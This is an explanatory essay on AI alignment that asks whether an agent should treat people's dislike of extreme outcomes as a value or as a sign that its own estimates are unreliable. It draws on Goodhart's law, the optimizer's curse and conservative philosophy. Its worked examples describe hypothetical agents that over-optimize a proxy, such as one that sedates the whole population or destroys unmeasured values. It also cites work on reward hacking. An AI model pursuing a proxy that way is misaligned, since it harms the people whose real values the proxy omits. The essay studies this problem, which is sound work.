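# Caution about extreme outcomes: a human value or a sign of unreliable estimates

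## Why an agent might be cautious about extreme outcomes

People tend to dislike radical, unfamiliar changes to the world, even changes that score well on a goal they have stated themselves. This dislike becomes a technical problem when an artificial agent (a system that picks actions by their expected results) learns what people want from what they say and choose. The agent will find the dislike in its data, and may treat it as one more thing people want or as a warning that its own estimates of value are unreliable so far from ordinary experience. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have encountered this problem mostly while working on over-optimization, where a goal that works well in ordinary use can produce bad results if an agent pursues it too hard.

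The familiar range is the set of situations in which someone has observed and tested people's value judgements. An extreme outcome is a state of the world far from those in which people formed or showed such judgements. It need not be violent or sudden. For example, a peaceful world in which nobody sleeps would be an extreme outcome.

### Proxies and strong optimization

Nobody can give an agent a complete account of what people want, so designers give it a proxy, a measurable or learned stand-in. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) mentions everyday examples such as test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. In the formal version in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), the true goal is a function G that assigns a number to every state of the world. The decision-maker does not know G well enough to act on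 it, and so acts on a second function, M, which was chosen because it mostly rises and falls with G in the familiar range.

Optimization is the search for states where M is high. A weak search compares a few ordinary options. A strong one ranges over a great many states, and the winners tend to be odd, for a reason that has more to do with budgets than with AI. Neth works through a toy case, built on a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. A world has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and its true value is x + y. The budget is finite: 2^x + 2^y may not exceed 20, so each further unit of either feature costs twice as much as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Start from a world with 3 of each, and let the agent raise happiness as far as it will go, giving up beauty only when the budget forces it to:

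| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

For a while the proxy is a good guide. But gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness means losing two units of beauty, and the agent makes that trade because its objective does not include beauty. The best world this budget allows has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty.

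Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if every feature uses up resources, and the proxy always rises with the features it counts, then an agent that maximizes the proxy reduces every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above that level, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts, and score higher, so it would not yet have maximized the proxy.

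The lopsided world need not be worse than the present one. If the same toy world starts at 2 and 2, with a true value of 4, the end point of 4.25 is a small improvement. To conclude that the lopsided world is worse, Neth adds the premise that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that any world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than this one. That seems right for most things people care about, but it is a claim about value that no theorem proves.

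### Extremal Goodhart

These failures are usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a policymaker uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it. The relevant one here is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy that tracks value in ordinary situations stops tracking it in extreme ones. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for, so a rule that predicts damage well from its readings on ordinary days becomes inaccurate in the worst storms.

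Sometimes the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but observers have seen too little of it to get its shape right, as when a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Sometimes the relation changes at some boundary, so even a perfect account of the familiar range is wrong beyond it. Noise is a milder problem than either. If a proxy equals true value plus random error, the top-scoring option will usually be worth less than its score, but it is still the best bet. Under extremal Goodhart, the top-scoring option may be among the worst.

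An agent that knew when further optimization of a proxy would start to reduce true value would stop before that point. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point in advance. They draw on mathematical results about the error, meaning the difference between proxy and goal, and about how often it takes very large values compared with the goal. Harder optimization keeps helping if large errors are rare enough, but if they are common enough, true value falls as the proxy rises. Telling which case holds requires knowing the distribution of the error, which requires a written definition of the true goal, and nobody has one. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but this is a judgement, since the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Their claim that nobody can locate the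 point in advance is better supported, because it assumes only that the goal has not been written down.

### Averaging over several hypotheses

One response is to stop giving the agent a single goal. It can hold several value hypotheses, each a candidate account of what people want, and give each a probability. It then rates an outcome s by the weighted average

p₁U₁(s) + p₂U₂(s) + … + pₙUₙ(s),

where Uᵢ(s) is the worth of s if hypothesis i is right, and pᵢ is the probability that it is right. As evidence about people comes in, the agent revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing so.

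Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that people want to feel content, and 0.4 to the hypothesis that they want to feel content and also to run their own lives. Better hospitals score 10 on both hypotheses. Sedating the whole population scores 100 on the first and −50 on the second. The average is 10 for hospitals and 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 for sedation, so the agent sedates everyone. If sedation scored −200 on the second hypothesis instead, its average would be −20 and the agent would build hospitals. Uncertainty alone therefore does not make the agent cautious. Its choice also depends on how bad it estimates sedation to be under the second hypothesis, which is an estimate about a world nobody has ever seen.

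In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski raises the general worry that a blend of somewhat wrong goals may be no safer to optimize than a single one, since the blend is also somewhat wrong. The blend may be closer to the right goal than its components are, and so tolerate more optimization before it fails, but Demski regards this as a difference of degree and suspects that with enough optimization it would fail about as badly. Averaging over hypotheses about the right goal does give the agent an incentive to hedge, because an outcome that is terrible under one hypothesis gets a lower score. Demski considers this incentive fairly weak, because the agent will still do something terrible under one hypothesis if it brings moderate gains under many others.

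Machine-learning engineers use several proxies at once to limit over-optimization, but Neth likewise concludes that this does not protect features that none of the proxies measure.

### Adding what designers know about over-optimization

*All I know is Goodhart* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a case in which the averaging objection is exactly right. The true goal U is V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the unknown error. If the agent thinks each possible error W is exactly as likely as its opposite, −W, the errors cancel in the average and only V remains. The average then doesn't reflect the agent's knowledge that V is wrong, so the agent acts as though V were the true goal.

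In Armstrong's example, a factory wants nails but counts straight pieces of metal. Ordinary running might yield 100 pieces, 90 of them good nails, while maximizing the count might yield a million pieces and no nails. The error is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. Adding it to the count gives the real goal, nails. Subtracting it instead gives a very strange goal, twice the pieces minus the nails, which scores 110 under ordinary running and two million when the count is maximized. The average of these two goals is the count of pieces.

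Nobody believes in the mirror image, and an agent that knew as much would behave differently. People who fear over-optimization expect all-out pursuit of the proxy to leave them worse off than some default policy. Armstrong turns that expectation into an inequality. Let π₀ be the default policy, π* the policy that maximizes V, and E the expected value. Then E(U | π*) < E(U | π₀), and putting V + W for U gives

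E(W | π₀) − E(W | π*) > E(V | π*) − E(V | π₀).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because π* does best on V by definition. So the agent can discard any candidate error unless all-out pursuit worsens it by more than the proxy gains. This rules out the mirror-image goal. The remaining errors no longer cancel, so the agent stops maximizing V alone.

This protection may be limited. A commenter on the post objected that the agent could look for a different policy that also scores very high on V, which the inequality would not penalize unless the designers knew more about the structure of W. Armstrong accepts that this single fact is not enough to arrive at a good goal.

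Richer knowledge changes the agent's behavior more. In an earlier example, from *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), Armstrong imagines 1,005 quantities, of which people care about 105. The agent knows 5 of these, but it does not know which of the other 1,000 quantities are the remaining 100. It has 1,000 units to invest, and each quantity gets steadily harder to raise. If the agent's goal includes only the 5 known quantities, it spends 200 units on each and nothing on the rest. If its goal is the average of all 105, it spreads its spending more widely but spends very little on the "stiff" quantities, which take 40 times the usual investment to raise.

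Armstrong then assumes that value is fragile in the strong sense that a world is only as good as the worst-off thing people care about. Once 40 of the 1,000 quantities are stiff, there is a roughly 99% chance that people care about at least one of them, and the agent has to raise everything together. The agent maximizes expected value in the same way in all three versions, so its caution comes from the assumption about what people value.

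Armstrong later turned this into a general argument in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). Armstrong argues that a designer who wants an agent to judge every outcome by the least favourable hypothesis should have a reason to think this works. The designer can then build that reason into the weighted average, where the agent can trade it off against other gains. Armstrong concedes that the Goodhart problem remains wherever the hypotheses omit a key variable. But a designer can follow this advice only if they know what the reason for caution is.

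### What the agent should conclude

Suppose an agent finds a plan for rearranging all of human life. The plan does well on every hypothesis the agent gives much weight. People who hear about it recoil, but most of them can't name anything specific it leaves out. What should the agent conclude from their reaction?

On the value reading, people dislike extreme outcomes in themselves, so a plan that leads to one is worse than its score by however much they mind how extreme it is. The epistemic reading treats this dislike as a sign that estimates of value are unreliable in extreme outcomes, so the plan's score deserves little trust.

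Armstrong's inequality is compatible with caution being either a human value or a response to unreliable estimates. It expresses the expectation that all-out pursuit of a goal will turn out badly, and it would hold whether people objected to the upheaval itself or to losses nobody had foreseen. Neth comes close to the explanation based on unreliable estimates, remarking in passing that there is some reason for the way things are, and that people who cannot measure everything that matters should not change the world radically.

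An agent might treat caution about extreme outcomes as a human value or as a response to unreliable estimates. Today both views will often lead it to reject a drastic plan, so an observer could not tell from a refusal which view it holds. Two tests can distinguish them. One is whether the agent's caution fades as it learns more about what the changed world would be like, since doubt about its estimates should fade but a dislike of the change itself need not. The other is whether people approve of a drastic change after living through it, though their approval might either correct an earlier misjudgement or reflect wants that the change has altered.

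Armstrong's 2019 posts contain both ideas. *All I know is Goodhart*, like other work, traces caution to uncertainty about stated goals. On this view, the designers' formula is a rough attempt at what they mean, and an agent that knows this will not follow it to the letter. By December, Armstrong also attributed part of the fear of over-optimization to features of human values, including the diminishing returns from most good things.

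## Dislike of radical change as something people value

An agent that adopts the value reading can write people's dislike of extreme outcomes as one more term in the score it gives to an outcome x:

U(x) = V(x) − c·d(x).

Here V(x) is the value people place on everything else about the outcome, d(x) is the outcome's distance from the familiar range, and c is the strength of the dislike, which determines how much other value people would give up to avoid one unit of distance.

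Suppose ordinary life scores 100 at distance 0, and the world in which nobody sleeps scores 130 because it gives people more of everything else they want. If the sleepless world's distance is 8 and c is 5, the penalty is 40 and the total is 90, so the agent chooses ordinary life. If the 130 began as a rough guess and decades of research confirmed it exactly, the total would still be 90, because the penalty does not depend on uncertainty about V. The agent would choose the sleepless world only if it learned that V is above 140, or that it had overestimated the distance or how much people mind it.

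If c is finite, a large enough V outweighs the penalty, so the penalty gives little protection against extremal Goodhart. If the agent mistakenly puts V at 1,000 instead of 130, subtracting 40 doesn't change its choice. The agent must also avoid double-counting. If V already includes people's distress at losing their old lives, a penalty for the same distress counts it twice.

### Other sources of the same reluctance

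Much reluctance to change can be explained without a penalty for distance from the status quo. One cause is the expense and effort of switching. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, mentions the metric system, which might suit the United States better but would be very expensive to adopt. To set these obstacles aside, Nebel imagines a genie who offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right, reversing every traffic sign and giving drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left, which suggests that they objected only to the difficulty of switching.

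The same test is harder to run on an extreme outcome. If a genie could create the sleepless world overnight at no expense, people who still refused would have some other reason. But if the genie also gave everyone memories of never having slept, the new world would be familiar from the start, and it is unclear whether the penalty would apply.

Diminishing returns can also keep an agent away from extremes, because most good things are worth less the more of them people already have. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, isolates this effect with a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn the robot stays put or moves one square. The true reward is either 1 for every turn on the left square or 1 for every turn on the right square, and the robot never finds out which. It assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left and 49.9% to the right, so a turn on the left is worth 0.501 on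 average and a turn on the right 0.499. These values don't fall as the robot spends more turns on a square, so it goes left and stays there forever.

Armstrong argues that ignoring the right-hand goal isn't a mistake, even though it had an almost even chance of being the true one. Someone who cares only about the right-hand reward, and doesn't yet know which goal the robot will find more probable, would agree in advance to this all-or-nothing policy. If each goal is equally likely to turn out more probable, a robot that pursues only the more probable one gives this person the full reward half the time. A robot that shuttles between the two sides always gives them less than half of it, because it wastes turns on the middle square.

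Armstrong then makes the rewards shrink slowly. After n turns on a square, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(log n + 1), which is about 0.13 after a thousand turns and 0.07 after a million. After a thousand turns on the left, another turn there is worth only about 0.06 once the robot allows for its uncertainty, while an early turn on the right is worth almost 0.5. The robot therefore moves to the right-hand square, and it keeps returning to both squares forever. Armstrong also has the robot discount later rewards, since otherwise no policy would be best. The result holds for any two probabilities above zero, though if the robot gave the right-hand goal a probability of only 1%, the left would stay more attractive for over 10^42 turns.

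This robot's goal doesn't refer to what is familiar. Diminishing returns count against lopsided outcomes, such as Armstrong's universe with twice as much friendship and no fun, but not against a universe with far more of both friendship and fun, however strange it is. Under the penalty formula, that universe could score lower than ordinary life.

Armstrong expects that if two small changes together leave the world as good as before, the same changes made a million times larger will typically leave it much worse. The penalty formula alone doesn't imply this. If V and distance both grow in proportion to the changes, the gain in V and the penalty still cancel at the larger scale. The larger changes make the world worse only if V has diminishing returns or the penalty grows faster than distance, as c·d² does.

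People may also resist a change because it would destroy particular things they love. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. In Cohen's view, someone who happily swaps a fine statue for a slightly better one has treated the first as a mere container of beauty. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses the bias as a rule that x should be replaced with y only if y − x > Δ(x), where x and y are what each thing is worth in itself and Δ(x) is the extra weight x has as the particular thing it is. If the statue is worth 10 and its Δ is 3, a replacement must be worth more than 13.

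Cohen's rule resembles the penalty formula, but Δ applies to a single thing, while d applies to a whole state of the world. Replacing the statue with a very similar one can break the rule even though the world remains as familiar as before. A new society on an empty planet might be extremely strange without destroying anything that anyone loves.

*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) describes a case in which a rule like Cohen's and a dislike of the unfamiliar would favour opposite choices. All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen wanted to preserve, begins to admit undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Just afterwards, its members get a chance to undo the changes. Cohen's rule protects valuable things that exist now, so it gives them some reason to keep the new college and none to restore the old one. A penalty on distance from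 the familiar favours restoration, because the old college is still the familiar one.

Attachment may not need a special term. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, attributes the reason to preserve things to people's psychological attachment to them and the pain of severing it. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that an old thing's historical significance can itself be a source of value. On either account, the loss belongs in V with every other gain and loss.

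### The case from conservative philosophy

A dislike of the unfamiliar as such is harder to find in the philosophical literature than a love of existing things. The closest description comes from the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1901–90), whose essay *On Being Conservative* presents conservatism as a disposition rather than a doctrine. People with this disposition value the present because it is familiar, not necessarily because they think it better than every alternative. Oakeshott's list of their preferences, which Monk (2021) quotes in *A Shott in the Dark*, ends with "present laughter to Utopian bliss", a preference someone could hold even while granting that the bliss has the higher V.

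Other items on the list fit the epistemic reading just as well. A person who prefers the tried to the untried may like the tried thing for its own sake, or may just trust it more. In *What Conservatives Value*, O'Hara argues that conservatives share no substantive set of values, since each inherits the values of a particular culture, and instead finds a common element in their view of knowledge.

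Oakeshott also thought that the disposition is weak or absent where the present offers little to enjoy, and strongest where people have much to enjoy and an evident risk of losing it (*Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*). In the formula, c would then vary with how good people's lives are. An agent that learned c from comfortable people and applied it to destitute people would protect conditions that the destitute want to leave.

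Cohen's essay contains an idea closer to Oakeshott's than the argument about statues. Cohen thought that people should accept some things as given and that an attitude of universal mastery is repugnant. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, likewise makes an appreciative stance towards the given world the most fundamental form of conservatism. An agent that redesigned all of human life would violate this attitude even if it did the job well. But the objection is to the redesigning, and d(x) measures only the result. A world that drifted into the same state with nobody in charge would incur the full penalty, even though nobody had exercised mastery over it.

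Many economists regard a preference for the status quo as irrational, so a designer might want the agent to filter it out of its data. Nebel's 2015 paper argues that the preference is sometimes fully rational. On some theories, a preference is rational if it would survive full information and clear thinking. Economists have found status quo bias even where people seem to know as much about the alternatives as about the current option, so more information would often leave it in place. The preference is also hard to dismiss as arbitrary on these theories. Preferring something because it is the present state seems no odder than preferring something because it benefits oneself, which few people consider irrational.

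This argument matters for an agent whose only evidence about value is what people want. Such an agent can dismiss people's dislike of change as an error only if its designers give it another standard.

Nebel's positive argument gives the value reading less support. It applies Cohen's principle without a new defence of it, and Nebel does not claim that being the status quo is itself a reason to prefer something. A preference for the status quo is justified when it responds to valuable things that exist now. This gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, and Nebel thinks that stopping them usually matters more than keeping the good things bound up with them. The blog essay *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that the principle merely turns status quo bias into a theory. Settling that requires evidence about how people choose, for instance from the reversal test, in which opponents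 of a change consider the opposite change.

### Staying out of extreme territory

Disagreement between moral theories provides a different argument. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, which Joe Carlsmith quotes at length in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Every line follows the same route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so passengers can board any train. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line ends in Richmond and the Green Line in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

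Alexander calls the ordinary cases, where moral systems agree, "Mediocristan" and the extreme cases, where they diverge, "Extremistan". Stealing from the poor is wrong under utilitarianism, religious morality and a morality of strict rules, because all three had to fit the same ordinary cases. Taken far enough, utilitarianism leads to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and religious morality leads to everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

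One reply is that people should not take simple extensions of their moral views to extremes. If every such extension has repellent results, perhaps people do agree on staying in Mediocristan, the range of familiar, moderate outcomes. They may value a balance of many goods, with none pursued so far that it does unacceptable harm to the others, and no single principle would capture that.

This is a plausible account of why such extremes repel people, but it only partly supports the view that caution about extremes is a human value. A desire for balance, like diminishing returns, is about how goods combine, and a very strange world could be well balanced. A universe of drugged rats also lacks nearly everything people care about, so V alone would rule it out. A clear case of disliking extremes as such would be if people were repelled by a world that does well on everything they can name.

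People also differ in which changes repel them. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a future that repeats the best experiences over and over, or one in which people have optimal experiences inside machines, cut off from reality. Their c must be small, at least for those changes.

### What counts as familiar, and to whom

The formula can produce a number only after someone decides what counts as familiar. Nebel points out that an outcome can be the status quo by one criterion and a departure from it by another. When Coca-Cola replaced its recipe in 1985 with one that had done better in blind tastings, customers objected to the withdrawal of the old recipe, even though they did not dislike the new taste. In the sleepless world, buildings and laws might stay the same while everyone's nights change completely, so its distance could be 2 or 8 depending on how much weight each feature gets.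 Those weights are judgements about what matters, and designers cannot measure d without making them first.

A harder question is whether the familiar range should move as people's lives change. Treat the earlier scores as yearly, so that the sleepless world gains 30 a year in V and loses 40 to its strangeness. If the familiar range stays where it is today, the world loses a net 10 a year forever, even once everyone alive was born there and finds sleep bizarre. The agent would then be judging people's lives by their ancestors' habits. If the range instead moves with experience, and the penalty lasts 30 years and then disappears, the losses stop at 300 and ten more years of gains make up for them. In that case, the dislike behaves much like a large one-time loss from the transition.

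A moving range also creates a loophole if the penalty grows faster than distance. With a penalty of c·d² and c = 5, a single change of 10 units adds a penalty of 500, but ten changes of 1 unit, with time to adjust after each, add only 50 in total. The agent could then take people almost anywhere, provided it went slowly. Under the plain formula, the total penalty is 50 either way.

Bader finds a related instability in Cohen's bias. Suppose someone wrongly replaces the statue worth 10 with the one worth 12. Because the new statue now exists, it gets its own extra weight, say 3 again. People who should have been sorry at the prospect of the swap should now be glad of it, because 12 + 3 is more than 10 + 3. They should also turn down the statue worth 14, although it was the right choice at the start.

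The same question arises about changes that people now value. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. An agent with a large c that took its familiar range from Franklin's contemporaries might have opposed a world in which women vote and few people are peasants.

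A defender of the value reading can answer that such gains were large enough to outweigh the penalty, but a c low enough to permit those changes would probably also permit some drastic changes that people reject today. The defender can also question the evidence, because under a moving range, people born after almost any lasting change would find it normal.

Yudkowsky expects a good future to disturb present-day people because it is better, even if it has no hidden flaw. As an exercise in fiction, Yudkowsky designed a world out of ideas that were arguably good but personally offensive. One idea was that talking about science in public would be as rude as giving away the end of a film. The world soon became so attractive that Yudkowsky began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be right. A dislike that fades once someone pictures the details looks more like a first impression than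 a lasting value. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one author's reaction to a world that author invented, and the dislike may have faded because picturing the details made the world familiar.

The essay also does not claim that a change is good because it frightens people. Yudkowsky warns that the vast majority of possible changes lead towards disorder, that very few discomforts come from things getting better, and that shocking people does not make anyone right. These warnings give an agent good reason to hesitate over a plan that frightens people, but that reason concerns V. A frightening world is probably worse in ways nobody has yet spelled out, and an agent could act on that expectation with c set to zero.

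## Dislike of radical change as a sign of unreliable estimates

On the epistemic reading, an agent subtracts nothing from an outcome's score merely because people dislike how strange it is. It treats the dislike as information about its own estimates. The agent never observes V(x), the value people place on an outcome x, and has only an estimate v:

v = V(x) + e(x).

The error e(x) averages zero, and its standard deviation σ (its typical size) grows with the outcome's distance d from the familiar range. People's reluctance to pursue outcomes far from that range is then evidence that σ is large there. It may also be evidence for a separate claim, that such outcomes are usually bad, and the agent's behaviour depends heavily on whether it accepts that claim.

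### Why estimates diverge away from the data

Curve fitting shows why the noise should grow. Suppose a drug reduces how much sleep people need, and an agent has ratings of 100, 103.75 and 107.5 for life with zero, one and two hours less sleep a night. A straight line through these points reaches 130 at eight hours less, which is the sleepless world. Adding ¼·h(h − 1)(h − 2) to the line, where h is the number of hours less sleep, gives a curve that still passes through all three points, because the added term is zero at each of them. Between those points, the curve differs from the line by less than 0.1, but at eight hours it reaches 214. Subtracting the term instead gives 46.

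Simplicity is weak evidence about how bodies and societies would work without sleep, so the agent has little reason to prefer the straight line for being simpler. More ratings between zero and two hours would not help much, since they would have to be accurate to within a tenth of a point to distinguish the curves.

### Shrinkage

An agent that knows how noisy an estimate is can correct for it by shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards the prior average, more strongly the noisier it is. Suppose that before estimating anything, the agent gives V a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation τ. The estimate v is normally distributed around V with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of V given v is proportional to

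exp[−(V − m)²/2τ²] × exp[−(v − V)²/2σ²].

The exponents add up to a quadratic in V, so the result is another bell curve. It peaks where (V − m)/τ² = (v − V)/σ², and solving for V gives

V = m + k(v − m), with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The lecture notes *Bayesian Inference* express the same result as an average of the prior mean and the data, each weighted by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Doubling an estimate's noise therefore cuts its precision to a quarter.

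Let m be 100, the score of ordinary life, let τ be 20, and let σ be 5 for each unit of distance:

| Distance | Noise σ | k | Plan estimated at 130 | Plan estimated at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.94 | 128 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.80 | 124 | 28 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.50 | 115 | 55 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.20 | 106 | 82 |

The correction can change the agent's choice. It lowers the estimate for a modest reform at distance 1 from 110 to about 109, and the estimate for the sleepless world from 130 to 106, so the agent now chooses the reform.

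### The optimizer's curse

An agent that skips this correction will usually be disappointed by what it chooses, even if its estimates are right on average, because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happened to be positive. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so someone who picks that option will on average expect 0.85 and get 0. With 30 options the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

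The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They corrected an error in their simulation in 2007. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they had published, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time.

The effect could be very large for an agent that searches through strange worlds. If 30 such worlds were all exactly as good as ordinary life and σ were 40, the best-looking one would seem about 80 points better.

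Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank options by their corrected values. If every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, the ranking stays the same, so the agent makes the same choice but expects less from it. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the blog post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label of 50. For each of the other nine, the commenter rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference between them to the true number of coins. The highest of these labels was 60, but all nine boxes held 45 coins.

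The correction requires a prior, which is often available for ordinary decisions. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which an analyst can learn the prior from a group of similar cases. For example, a company that has launched fifty products knows roughly how well a typical launch does. No one has comparable data on sleepless worlds, so the agent has to get m from an argument.

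### Why uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious

After shrinkage, the sleepless world still scores higher than ordinary life, 106 to 100, so an agent with only these two options abolishes sleep. More noise would not reverse this order, because k is always above zero and an estimate that starts above the prior mean stays above it.

The remaining uncertainty makes no difference to an agent that maximizes expected value. The three curves give the sleepless world values of 46, 130 and 214. If they are equally likely, the average is 130, the same value the agent would use if it were sure of the straight line. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Inverse Reward Design* about robots that are unsure of their goal. Planning for the expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average reward function, so the robot ignores its uncertainty.

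Shrinkage also raises the estimates of outcomes that look terrible. Suppose a plan at distance 8 horrifies people, and the agent translates their reaction into an estimate of 10, which shrinkage raises to 82. If the only alternative is an ordinary misfortune that the agent reliably estimates at 75, it will choose the plan that horrified people.

Caution therefore needs a further premise. It could be that most large changes make things worse, in which case m should fall with distance. It could also be that the step is irreversible, which is a reason to wait for better estimates, or that the agent is risk-averse and counts uncertainty itself against a plan.

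### The claim that most large changes make things worse

The usual defence of this claim is that the present world already suits people well. Natural selection adapted them to the planet, and they have spent thousands of years arranging their surroundings to their liking. The world is now far better for them than a random arrangement of matter would be, so a large random change would almost certainly make it worse.

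A toy model shows how strongly size matters. Describe the world by n features, and suppose that its value depends only on how far it is from the best possible world, with nearer being better. The present world is at distance R from the best one. A change of size r improves things only if

cos θ > r/2R,

where θ is the angle between the change and the direction of the best world. A change larger than 2R makes things worse whatever its direction. With 100 features, nearly all random directions are close to a right angle from the good one. A random change of size R/5 then helps about one time in six, and a random change of size R helps less than one time in a million. Biologists use similar geometry to explain why large mutations rarely benefit an organism.

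To add this premise to the shrinkage formula, let the prior mean fall by 10 for each unit of distance, so that m = 100 − 10d. At distance 8 it is 20, and the corrected value of the sleepless world is 20 + 0.2 × (130 − 20) = 42. The agent now keeps ordinary life. The same calculation can be written as

kv + (1 − k)·100 − (1 − k)·10d.

The last term is a penalty for distance, 64 points here, and it resembles the c·d term in the value reading. But its size depends on the noise. As σ falls towards zero, k rises towards 1 and the penalty disappears. With these numbers, the agent would accept the sleepless world once σ fell below about 12.

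One objection is that the one-in-a-million odds do not apply, because an agent looking for changes people would like does not choose its plans at random. The defender can reply that v already includes the benefit of choosing carefully, while m is the expected value of such a plan before anyone has estimated it. This reply works only if the agent knows how noisy v is.

The present world may also be far from the best one. Natural selection favoured reproduction, which is only loosely related to living well, and the people who arranged the world did so mostly for their own benefit. For someone with a bad life, R may be large, and large improvements are then possible in the toy model.

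Some defenders add that if people could have foreseen a better world and reached it, they would have done so already. This argument is weak when new technology creates new options. Before vaccination, nobody could have chosen a world without smallpox, even if they saw its advantages, and many proposals from a very capable AI would also involve options that were not available before. The premise is therefore convincing for changes made without regard to what people want, but much less certain for carefully chosen ones.

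### Errors in the agent's model and errors in people's judgement

An estimate may be wrong because the agent has misunderstood people, or because people themselves judge badly in unfamiliar situations. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, has argued that researchers neglect the second possibility. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of this problem. An AI that faithfully served its users could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development fell behind and their value judgements became essentially random. It might offer pleasures as hard to resist as an addictive game, or, while sincerely trying to help, produce extremely persuasive but wrong moral arguments.

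One reply is that people can notice when a case is strange and think it through slowly, and that explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but they can also err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe.

Another reply is that values cannot be mistaken, because there is no further standard to judge them by. A person asked to compare two utterly alien worlds might simply be indifferent. Dai answers that people's values apply to their mental models of the world, and that people cannot build a model of a sufficiently alien situation. This is enough to support the epistemic reading even if values are never wrong, because a person's rating of a world they cannot picture is poor evidence of whether they would want to live in it.

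If the two kinds of error are independent, their variances add. A total σ of 40 could come from a σ of 32 for errors in the agent's model of people and a σ of 24 for errors in people's own judgement, since 32² + 24² = 40². An agent that came to understand people perfectly would still have a σ of 24. In the sleep example, its corrected value would rise from 42 to about 65, well short of 100. Asking more people would not remove errors of judgement that they all share.

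*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) presents a training method that measures the two sources separately. It combines the model's own uncertainty with the spread among several simulated human ratings, and lowers an action's score when either is high. But the spread measures only disagreement, so it would be zero if every rater misjudged a strange outcome in the same way.

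### Learning how far to trust people

Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019) describes a robot that learns to correct people's estimates of their own uncertainty. The robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point each turn. Its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby. The robot then spares the baby and crushes some vases, which people also valued but had forgotten to mention.

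To fix this, Armstrong has the robot treat the baby as one example of the things it should not crush. In a grid with six types of unfamiliar object, the robot learns that people typically value about one object in six, and that it loses 10 points for crushing a valued one. Crushing an unknown object therefore loses it an average of 10/6, or about 1.67 points, so it will go one turn out of its way to avoid the object but not two. Its best route loses 9 points for time and crushes two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3.

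Now suppose that people, looking back, value one object in three. They first estimate one in twelve. They raise this to one in nine after the robot has crushed too many things, then to one in six after hearing repeatedly that they underestimate, and stop there. The robot notices that every correction was upward and too small, so it raises its own estimate directly to one in three. Crushing an unknown object now loses 3.33 points on average, and the robot's new route risks crushing only one such object. If it learned that people valued still more of the objects, it would take the longest and safest route.

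This robot is cautious even though it maximizes expected value, because crushing an object can lose points but never gain any. The premise that most changes are harmful is built into the example. If crushing an object were as likely to gain 10 points as to lose 10, it would not change the robot's score on average, and the robot would drive straight through.

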